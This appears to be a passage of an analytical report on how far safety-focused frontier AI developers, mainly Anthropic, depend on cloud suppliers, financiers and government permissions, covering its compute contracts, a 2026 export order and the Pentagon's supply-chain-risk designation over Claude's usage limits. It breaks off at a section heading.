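# How fragile are safety-focused frontier AI developers to exclusion by governments and infrastructure suppliers?

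## What does a frontier AI developer depend on, and who can cut it off?

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google's parent company, Alphabet. Building such models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Anthropic rents most of its compute from larger firms and reaches many customers through those firms' platforms. The US government can also restrict what Anthropic sells and to whom.

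Exclusion means losing an input, a market or a permission because someone else withholds it. Often an intermediary does this, meaning a firm that stands between the developer and the inputs it needs or the customers it serves, such as a cloud provider, chip maker, app store or reseller. Exclusion matters for safety because some people hope to reduce the risks of AI by keeping cautious companies among the leaders, and a company that loses its chips or customers will not stay among them for long.

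### What makes a developer "safety-focused"

A safety-focused developer binds itself to safety limits that its main rivals have not all accepted. It typically publishes a policy stating which tests and safeguards it requires before releasing a model. Its contracts may also include usage limits, which forbid customers from using a model for certain purposes, such as fully autonomous weapons. Some developers also write a public purpose into their charters.

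Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.

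Critics dispute how much this governance structure constrains the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders, who control 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote through a single special share, can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has reason to sound ordinary, so the filing may understate its commitments. But rivals also publish safety policies, and Anthropic differs from them in degree.

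In this report, "safety-focused" need only mean that a company has kept a limit that a powerful customer wanted removed. Anthropic meets that test. According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's product for "all lawful purposes" and attacked the company for insisting on guardrails around autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

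### The layers of dependence

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the industry as a network of organisations rather than a straight chain, and reports a concern that heavy dependence on a few of them could make failures cascade. Market concentration varies greatly between layers of the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares in a market. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

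By this measure, the markets nearest the developer look fairly open. Frontier-model usage scores about 1,150 and cloud platforms 1,410, the latter roughly the score of a market split equally among seven firms. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, has three suppliers and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one component, scores 8,100 because a single firm, Taiwan's TSMC, does close to 90 percent of it. The machines that print the most advanced circuits all come from the Dutch company ASML, so that market scores the maximum of 10,000. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such concentrated markets is losing the input altogether. Each input is a small share of the final product's cost, so a higher price would barely matter, but a missing input can't be replaced.

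The index doesn't show where a single developer is most exposed, though. ASML sells machines to chip manufacturers, so a stoppage there would affect every developer, and only slowly, because chips already installed keep running. Electricity is similar. Utilities and grid operators control it, and the grid is slow to connect new supply, so a refused connection would hold back expansion while existing data centres kept running. A supplier can single out one developer only where it deals with that developer by name, which happens mostly at the layers that score as least concentrated. A low score also doesn't show how long a customer would need to switch suppliers.

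A developer can lose its cloud capacity within months. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus (cited in Your AI Reference, 2026). Building a data centre takes much longer than that, so a developer that lost its capacity would need another provider with idle chips, preferably ones its software already runs on.

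Investors, lenders and the stock market control capital. Losing access to it would take time to hurt a developer, at least in the case of Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. But Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts those obligations with customers who can leave at any time. Some of the financiers are also suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets, so a developer shut out of a large market might miss a target and lose funding as well as sales.

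Legal permission is the dependency that a developer can lose within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it.

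The same letter also affected Anthropic's staff and distribution. A company usually loses staff gradually, as people resign, but the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so they lost access to the models at once. Businesses that bought the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), because the duty to comply fell on the models' supplier and not on the platforms or their customers. Selling through several platforms protects a developer against the loss of one platform, but it did not help against an order addressed to the developer itself.

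### Renting compute and owning it

Google DeepMind depends less on outside suppliers for most of these layers. Its parent designs AI chips, runs its own data centres, pays for them largely from an established advertising business, and distributes models through its own search engine, phones and cloud. No outside compute provider can cut DeepMind off at 90 days' notice. Google also rents chips to competitors, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a reported deal to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. But Google needs the same few firms for memory, packaging and lithography as everybody else, and an export order would bind it just as firmly. DeepMind also depends on its parent, which decides how much compute it gets and could set aside its safety limits. Because the parent does business in many markets, a displeased government has more ways to put pressure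 on it. On balance, DeepMind is much safer from suppliers than developers that rent their compute, but only slightly safer, if at all, from governments.

### Three routes to exclusion

A government can deny a developer an input or a market, or press intermediaries to do so, and private companies can withdraw on their own. These routes differ in who decides and in what the developer can do about it.

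State refusal, in which a government declines to buy or withholds a licence, is the simplest form of exclusion. If a government declines to buy, the developer loses only that government's business, but a refused licence can close whole markets, as happened in June 2026. The developer can negotiate or sue, but in the United States it cannot easily know the rules beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls and supply-chain designations.

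A government puts pressure on intermediaries when it tells other firms to stop dealing with the target, which lawyers call a secondary boycott. Woll, in *How governments are weaponising the private sector*, explains that this appeals to governments because private companies now control much of the strategic infrastructure and technology they want to use as leverage. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. Because the large cloud providers sell to the US military, the announcement, taken literally, threatened Anthropic's compute and much of its distribution, which would have been a far greater loss than the Pentagon's own contract. Quartz (2026) adds that the government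 had never before applied the supply-chain-risk label, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, to an American company.

In a private withdrawal, the intermediary acts for its own reasons, which may be commercial rivalry, legal caution or a quarrel over terms. Economists call the case of rivalry foreclosure, which Akimitsu, summarising the literature, defines as using control over a bottleneck input to deny it to downstream competitors. Any developer that rents compute from a competitor is exposed to this. The developer's remedies are also weaker, because it can invoke its contract or antitrust law but not the constitutional arguments it could use against a government.

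From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a developer is being excluded by a formal order or by informal pressure. Within days of Hegseth's announcement, private companies had begun to move away from Anthropic's tools, although the Pentagon had not yet said which law it was relying on. The companies may have thought they were obeying an order, or they may just have wanted to avoid trouble. Limits on sales can be similarly informal. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* cites OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no formal prohibition was in force.

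### Chokepoints, and what the theory leaves out

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of why a state can conscript private firms. Newcomers to an economic network attach themselves to the participants that already have the most connections, because doing so is cheaper and more useful, and over time most traffic runs through a few hubs. Nobody designs these hubs for coercion, but once they exist, individual firms find them very hard to avoid. A government with authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

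The chokepoint effect requires a central node, a state with physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and domestic institutions that let the state give the node orders. Farrell and Newman show why the institutions matter by comparing SWIFT with the internet. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that linked some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016, both to gather information and to cut countries off, because together they had jurisdiction over it and the legal tools to compel it. The internet's hubs were mostly in the United States, and American agencies collected vast amounts of information from them, but the US government lacked the institutions to make its internet companies exclude anyone.

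An American AI developer fits the model closely. Its cloud providers are hubs under US jurisdiction, and the developer is also one for its foreign customers. In 2026, export-control law supplied the kind of tool that Farrell and Newman had found missing for internet companies, although Rozenshtein judged the legal authority for the June order only plausible. But the theory describes states coercing foreign adversaries, who have few rights in the coercing state's courts, while a domestic company is easier to reach and has more legal protection.

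Farrell and Newman concede that the theory fails where no hub exists, as in the diversified world oil market, and that threatened states build alternatives. Its treatment of companies is a more serious weakness. *Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) quotes Farrell and Newman's 2021 admission that they had treated businesses as "passive transmitters of state policy". A cloud provider can use its revenue, lawyers and political connections to resist a government's order to drop a developer, and it may own a stake in that developer.

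Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, found evidence that governments have less influence over the owners of newer transatlantic submarine cables than over the owners of older ones, and can exploit the newer cables only with corporate support. Telecommunications companies, many of them wholly or partly state-owned, built an earlier generation of cables; TAT-14, which closed in December 2020, belonged to a consortium of 48. Google, Amazon and Facebook have since funded many of the replacements, although the two networks look about equally centralised on a map. Gjesvik attributes the change in government influence to the balance of power between state and company, how far their interests coincide, the network's physical structure, and whether the state's demand seems legitimate.

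Cables are only one case, and a cloud provider with large military contracts may yield to government pressure more readily than a cable owner. Still, the objection means that the success of state pressure on intermediaries depends on whether Amazon, Google and other companies think resisting is worth the consequences, which can't be determined from a diagram of the network. A company free to resist an order to cut off a developer is also free to cut that developer off without an order.

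### Measuring fragility

A developer's fragility depends on how likely exclusion is, how much the developer would lose, and how long recovery would take. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate because there have been few cases and the odds change with the government in office and the developer's own conduct. The loss depends on which layer is cut off and by what route. For example, losing one Pentagon contract does much less damage than losing all cloud capacity.

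Losing all revenue for five weeks costs a developer about as much as losing a tenth of it for a year (0.1 × 52 = 5.2 weeks' revenue), but the five-week blackout may do more lasting harm if customers spend it finding a replacement. Replacements can appear quickly. The day after Anthropic's June withdrawal, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any business can download and run on its own hardware. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised the model on the promise of access without borders. A government can restore a permission in an afternoon, but customers who have rebuilt their systems around another model may take far longer to return, and some will not.

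## How much does Anthropic depend on suppliers that are also its rivals?

Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which all develop AI models that compete with Claude. The terms are public because Anthropic had to disclose its main obligations in the prospectus for its share listing, which it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended in November. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit Anthropic to payments over roughly seven to ten years, while the agreements with SpaceX could end in the spring of 2027.

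### The main contracts

Anthropic's cloud contracts include minimum commitments, which are sums a customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) uses the amended figures from the 2 November filing, in which the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Google's is the largest at $121.3 billion, up from about $114.5 billion in the October version. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the contracts can end.

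| Supplier | Amount | Term | Published exit terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic may leave if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic may leave if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic may leave after an unfixed material breach, and may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
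| SpaceX (two agreements) | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for extra TPUs (Google's AI chips) | Estimated $125bn to $150bn | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The sum depends on delivery, pricing and deployment conditions |

Anthropic can afford these bills for now. Spread evenly, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year by Sean's arithmetic. Including its other contracts, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September. It had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, and about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. At that pace, losing all revenue for five weeks would cost about $6.5 billion (16.96 × 5/13), which Anthropic could easily absorb.

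Losing customers for years would be far more serious. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, which is small compared with what it has promised to spend with cloud providers. If a government closed a large market to Anthropic, the company's income would fall, but its minimum payments to those providers would stay the same. A long exclusion from customers could therefore cause trouble with suppliers, even if no supplier wanted it.

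### Why the published totals disagree

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion, and some articles misdescribe what they count. Kahn reports that Anthropic pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure combines the three firm minimums from October, which total $269.4 billion, with SpaceX's $120.5 billion, which is a maximum and can shrink if either side leaves.

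*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) says that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with various providers on 31 December 2025. This conflicts with figures Reuters took from a confidential draft of the prospectus. A Chinese-language summary of those figures, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), puts Anthropic's non-cancellable hosting and compute commitments at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, and its long-term commitments at more than $417 billion by early 2026. The December date probably marks the end of an accounting year, after which Anthropic signed many separate contracts.

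Other discrepancies come from timing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, worked from a draft and put Microsoft's share at $31 billion and the whole bill at up to $750 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a ledger of compute contracts, put it at about $900.9 billion by 10 November.

About half of that last figure, $451.2 billion, is future rent on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by the end of September. Some of the total may never fall due. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional or open to termination, for instance because the other company still had to get financing or permits. The $276.2 billion is a much better measure of what Anthropic must pay its three big rivals.

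### When can a supplier stop?

The published exit terms mostly cover when Anthropic may stop paying. Outsiders know much less about when Google, Amazon or Microsoft may suspend or end service. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits filed in October includes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and a lease for chips, but no cloud hosting contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

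The term "non-cancelable" can mislead because it describes Anthropic's duty to pay rather than any duty of the supplier to deliver. Guaranteed income gives the supplier good reason to deliver, but cloud providers' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer that fails to pay, creates a security risk or exposes the provider to legal liability. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated limits on those rights, but a provider is very unlikely to give up the right to stop service when a government orders it to.

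If a cloud company broke its contract, the remedy in the published terms would be for Anthropic to leave, which wouldn't help if it needed to keep using the service. Anthropic could presumably also sue for damages and might win a great deal of money years later, but neither remedy would restore its access to chips within a week.

Suppliers can also fall short unintentionally. Sean reports that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. In its amended filing, Anthropic added a warning that some of its providers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, deliver less or charge more without it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

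### The SpaceX agreements

The agreements with SpaceX are different because either side can leave without giving a reason. They have also grown quickly. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By September the maximum in Anthropic's draft prospectus had reached $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By October it was $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

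The October terms kept the 90-day clause but delayed when it could first be used. Either company could have given notice after three months under the June terms. Neither can now do so until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic thus gained several months of security along with the extra capacity.

SpaceX wanted the contract to be short-term. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk's explanation that "we might need the compute back at some point", and he has since publicly attached his own conditions to the capacity. The arrangement also suits Anthropic in one respect, because it can stop paying SpaceX on 90 days' notice, whereas it must pay Amazon until 2036. But SpaceX can also leave the contract at little cost.

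### If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity

If SpaceX gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic could lose all the capacity they provide by the middle of 2027. The passage of Anthropic's prospectus that describes the initial periods gives the months in which they end but not the days. Notice on 1 January 2027 would end the first agreement on 1 April, and notice on 1 March would end the second on 30 May. If the initial periods run to the last day of those months, the agreements would end on 1 May and 29 June instead.

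The share of Anthropic's monthly compute spending that would disappear can't be estimated directly from its third-quarter bill, because SpaceX was charging a lower rate then. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, or $3.29 billion a month. Dividing $3.1 billion by that monthly figure would wrongly give a share of 94 percent.

Correcting for this requires knowing what Anthropic paid SpaceX in that quarter. In its quarterly report, SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its $14.575 billion of revenue, about $5.03 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that neither company's filings identify this customer, and that the identification with Anthropic comes from a Bloomberg report. The identification is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments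 in the same quarter.

Taking the identification as correct, Anthropic spent about $4.83 billion with everyone else, or $1.61 billion a month. With SpaceX at its full rate, SpaceX's share would be

3.1 / (3.1 + 1.61) = 66 percent.

This is probably too high, since Anthropic's other contracts are growing as well. Cape Fear Advisors puts the payments expected in the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion on longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion on conditional or terminable ones. Together that is about $4.2 billion a month, so the share becomes

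3.1 / (3.1 + 4.2) = 42 percent.

The second estimate is probably too low for spring 2027, because payments are rising and a yearly average includes the larger bills of the following summer. The true figure for April or May is likely to be around half. The published monthly rate combines both agreements, so it can't be used to work out how much of the loss would come with the first one.

However, spending is a poor measure of capacity. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50 percent, a figure used here only for illustration, the SpaceX capacity would be worth $2.07 billion a month at long-term prices. Its share of total capacity would fall to between 33 and 56 percent, but losing it would still be severe.

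The chips also differ, so an hour of use is not worth the same on each. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes the first SpaceX data centre as a mix of three types of Nvidia processor, and Google's and Amazon's chips differ even more. The article also reports that Anthropic meant the capacity mainly for inference (running finished models for users), especially for Claude subscribers. A sudden loss might therefore first cause slower service and tighter usage caps. Anthropic would have to ration some users, though its software for moving work between different chips would let it choose which ones.

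Replacing SpaceX's capacity in time would be difficult, and the danger is concentrated in 2027. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts falls due after September 2027, so most of that capacity will arrive months after the SpaceX agreements could end. If SpaceX gave notice in 2028, the loss might matter little to Anthropic, which already plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute as new facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's compute first.

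### Would SpaceX want to leave?

SpaceX has argued that it could do without Anthropic. In late May 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its Anthropic agreements as exhibits. SpaceX replied on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them. In the reply, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

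This letter deserves some scepticism. SpaceX was explaining why it need not publish the contracts, so it had a reason to make the customer sound replaceable. It also wrote the letter when the rate was $1.25 billion a month. Replacing a customer that pays $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, is harder because only a few companies in the world could pay that much. SpaceX could not easily dismiss a customer that supplies a third of its revenue.

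On the other hand, most of those few companies are frontier developers or their backers, and they are also short of compute. SpaceX could also keep the chips for its own model, Grok. Musk might think a stronger Grok and a weaker Claude are worth the lost revenue. So SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic gives it a good reason to keep supplying Anthropic until it has another use for the capacity, but not much reason to continue after that.

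### Supplier, shareholder, customer, competitor

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it, buy its models for their own use or products, and compete with it. In its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that suppliers with these overlapping roles could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete.

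A supplier could do this without breaking a contract, by delivering a new generation of chips to its own research teams first, or by offering Anthropic extra capacity later and charging more for it. Anthropic might not be able to tell this from an ordinary shortage. It would fall slightly further behind with each generation of models, which would gradually exclude it from the frontier. The filings contain no evidence that any of the three suppliers has done this.

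The suppliers' money comes with conditions. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through December 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute contracts. That commitment falls by up to $10 billion if Google instead exercises an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and promised up to $15 billion more.

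Amazon provides its additional financing in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic passes milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Rijo describes such terms as tied to the number of chips delivered, although Anthropic has redacted the exact quantities. If the milestones work this way, late deliveries by Amazon could also delay its financing, leaving Anthropic short of both chips and the money to buy them elsewhere.

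Broadcom, which helps supply Google's chips and does not sell a rival to Claude, offers a still narrower kind of finance. It will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) instead of rent on leased equipment. The notes carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent during a breach. The agreement forbids Broadcom to pay out any of the money in cash, and Anthropic can use the credit only to obtain more equipment from Broadcom, so it would not help Anthropic move to another supplier.

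None of this gives the suppliers much formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Ownership is also capped at 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. The lack of votes protects Anthropic's independence better than the caps do, because each investor can waive its own cap, and money that a cap keeps from becoming shares stays in Anthropic as an interest-free loan. A company that supplies Anthropic's chips can still influence it in other ways.

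### Selling Claude through the clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through the online marketplaces of the same cloud companies. These sales rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙. EconoTimes gives 48 percent for the first half of 2026, which is about $7.8 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

Reuters calculated that in 2025 Amazon and Google took about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in for Anthropic, roughly $351 million in total. In return, Anthropic gets access to customers who already have accounts, contracts and security approvals with a cloud provider. Anthropic told investors that no single company could easily build the same reach. That seems fair, because a young company would have needed years to win those approvals one customer at a time.

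According to the draft prospectus, the cloud providers that compete with Anthropic can also see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate compute and how hard they promote its models. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 percent of it, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A dispute with either company could therefore delay payments from customers who had no complaint about Claude.

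Amazon could also withhold some of what it owes Anthropic, rather than just pay late. It still holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Zinner reports, Amazon may choose to recover the money by subtracting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This is an ordinary protection for a lender, and the sum is small beside Anthropic's cash, but few lenders also rent the borrower its equipment and collect part of its income.

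Losing a big cloud company would thus reduce both Anthropic's capacity and its sales. Anthropic would recover some of those sales, since customers could buy directly from it or through another cloud, and those that depend heavily on Claude probably would. But others would find it easier to stay where their data already is and pick another model from the same marketplace, perhaps the cloud provider's own.

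### Does mutual dependence protect Anthropic?

The suppliers' sales to Anthropic are weak evidence for the usual reassurance that they need Anthropic too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier by that supplier's total revenue. The result is 63 percent for SpaceX, but only 4.1 percent for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. The last three could lose Anthropic as a customer and remain highly profitable.

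Company-wide revenue understates the stakes for the cloud divisions. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19 percent of the signed backlog at Amazon's cloud division, and an executive there would be reluctant to give that up. Amazon could resell the capacity fairly easily while compute remains scarce, but the loss would hurt much more in a slump.

The shareholdings protect Anthropic better, at least in Amazon's case. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If withdrawing its capacity reduced Anthropic's value by only a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, or more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked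 more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business.

Google's incentives are more mixed. It also has a large investment to protect, but its Gemini models are at the frontier and would gain some of the customers Claude lost. The size of its stake is also less clear. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Alphabet's 2026 filings do not name Anthropic, and that Alphabet's investments in all private companies total about 31 percent of its yearly revenue, so the stake in Anthropic cannot be worth more than that.

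A cutoff would also hurt Anthropic sooner than Amazon. Anthropic would start turning users away as soon as the capacity stopped, while Amazon could wait for the lower figure in its accounts to recover. Being able to wait would give Amazon the stronger position in a dispute, even if it eventually lost more money. Anthropic's managers know this and may give way early to avoid a dispute, which outsiders would never see.

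Mutual dependence therefore makes it unlikely that Amazon or Google will abruptly cut Anthropic off for commercial reasons. It gives much less protection against them putting other needs ahead of Anthropic's, and SpaceX may lose interest in supplying Anthropic as soon as it has another use for its chips. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic might still stop supplying it if its government told it to choose.

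### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI, which has made no comparable public filing, depends more heavily on single suppliers. The only current figure for its spending with Microsoft is a $250 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. That is about 34 percent of the $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI compute contracts counted by AIStockWire. About $300 billion more goes to Oracle. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in contracts for Anthropic, and minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together make up about 41 percent of that.

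These figures are face values from filings and announcements, and they include maximum amounts as well as firm commitments. Nobody has published whether either side can cancel $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI may be more tightly bound to Microsoft than Anthropic is to any supplier, or it may have ways out of its contracts that Anthropic lacks.

Oracle does not compete with OpenAI at the frontier, but Microsoft and Amazon both develop models. Amazon's share of the ledger implies about $138 billion from OpenAI, which brings OpenAI's commitments to rivals to roughly 53 percent of its total. Anthropic's figure is roughly 59 percent if its SpaceX commitment is counted at its maximum. The difference is too small to mean much given the quality of the data. Any developer that needs this much compute and has no parent company to build it ends up renting from competitors. OpenAI is in nearly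 the same position as Anthropic, even though it did not keep the limits that brought Anthropic into conflict with the Pentagon.

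## Can a government blacklist a developer over its usage limits?

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon was about two contract terms that forbade the military to use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". When Anthropic refused to drop them, the US government shut it out of military work, told every federal agency to stop using its models, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it altogether. Courts have since struck down most of these measures but have let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems.

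### From a contract term to a ban

The best record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin harshly criticized the government's conduct, but neither side disputed the basic facts she set out. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, always under the two limits. In that period the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

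The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

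The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore about who should decide, since Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the law alone and the Pentagon would not give a supplier any say over lawful operations.

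Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

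The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. It is unclear whether officials could also use it to force a developer to supply a model on terms it had rejected, and Hegseth never tried. His threat to do so matters mainly as evidence of what he believed. Lin saw a contradiction in treating a company as essential to national security and then, days later, as a danger to it. The two ideas conflict less than she suggests, because it is dangerous to depend on an essential supplier that might refuse. But hardly anyone would force a suspected saboteur to supply software for military systems, so the threat makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

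Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

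The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo, dated 2 March, explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, as Anthropic received the news, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the later appeals ruling, dates it to 6 March.

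### What the two laws allow

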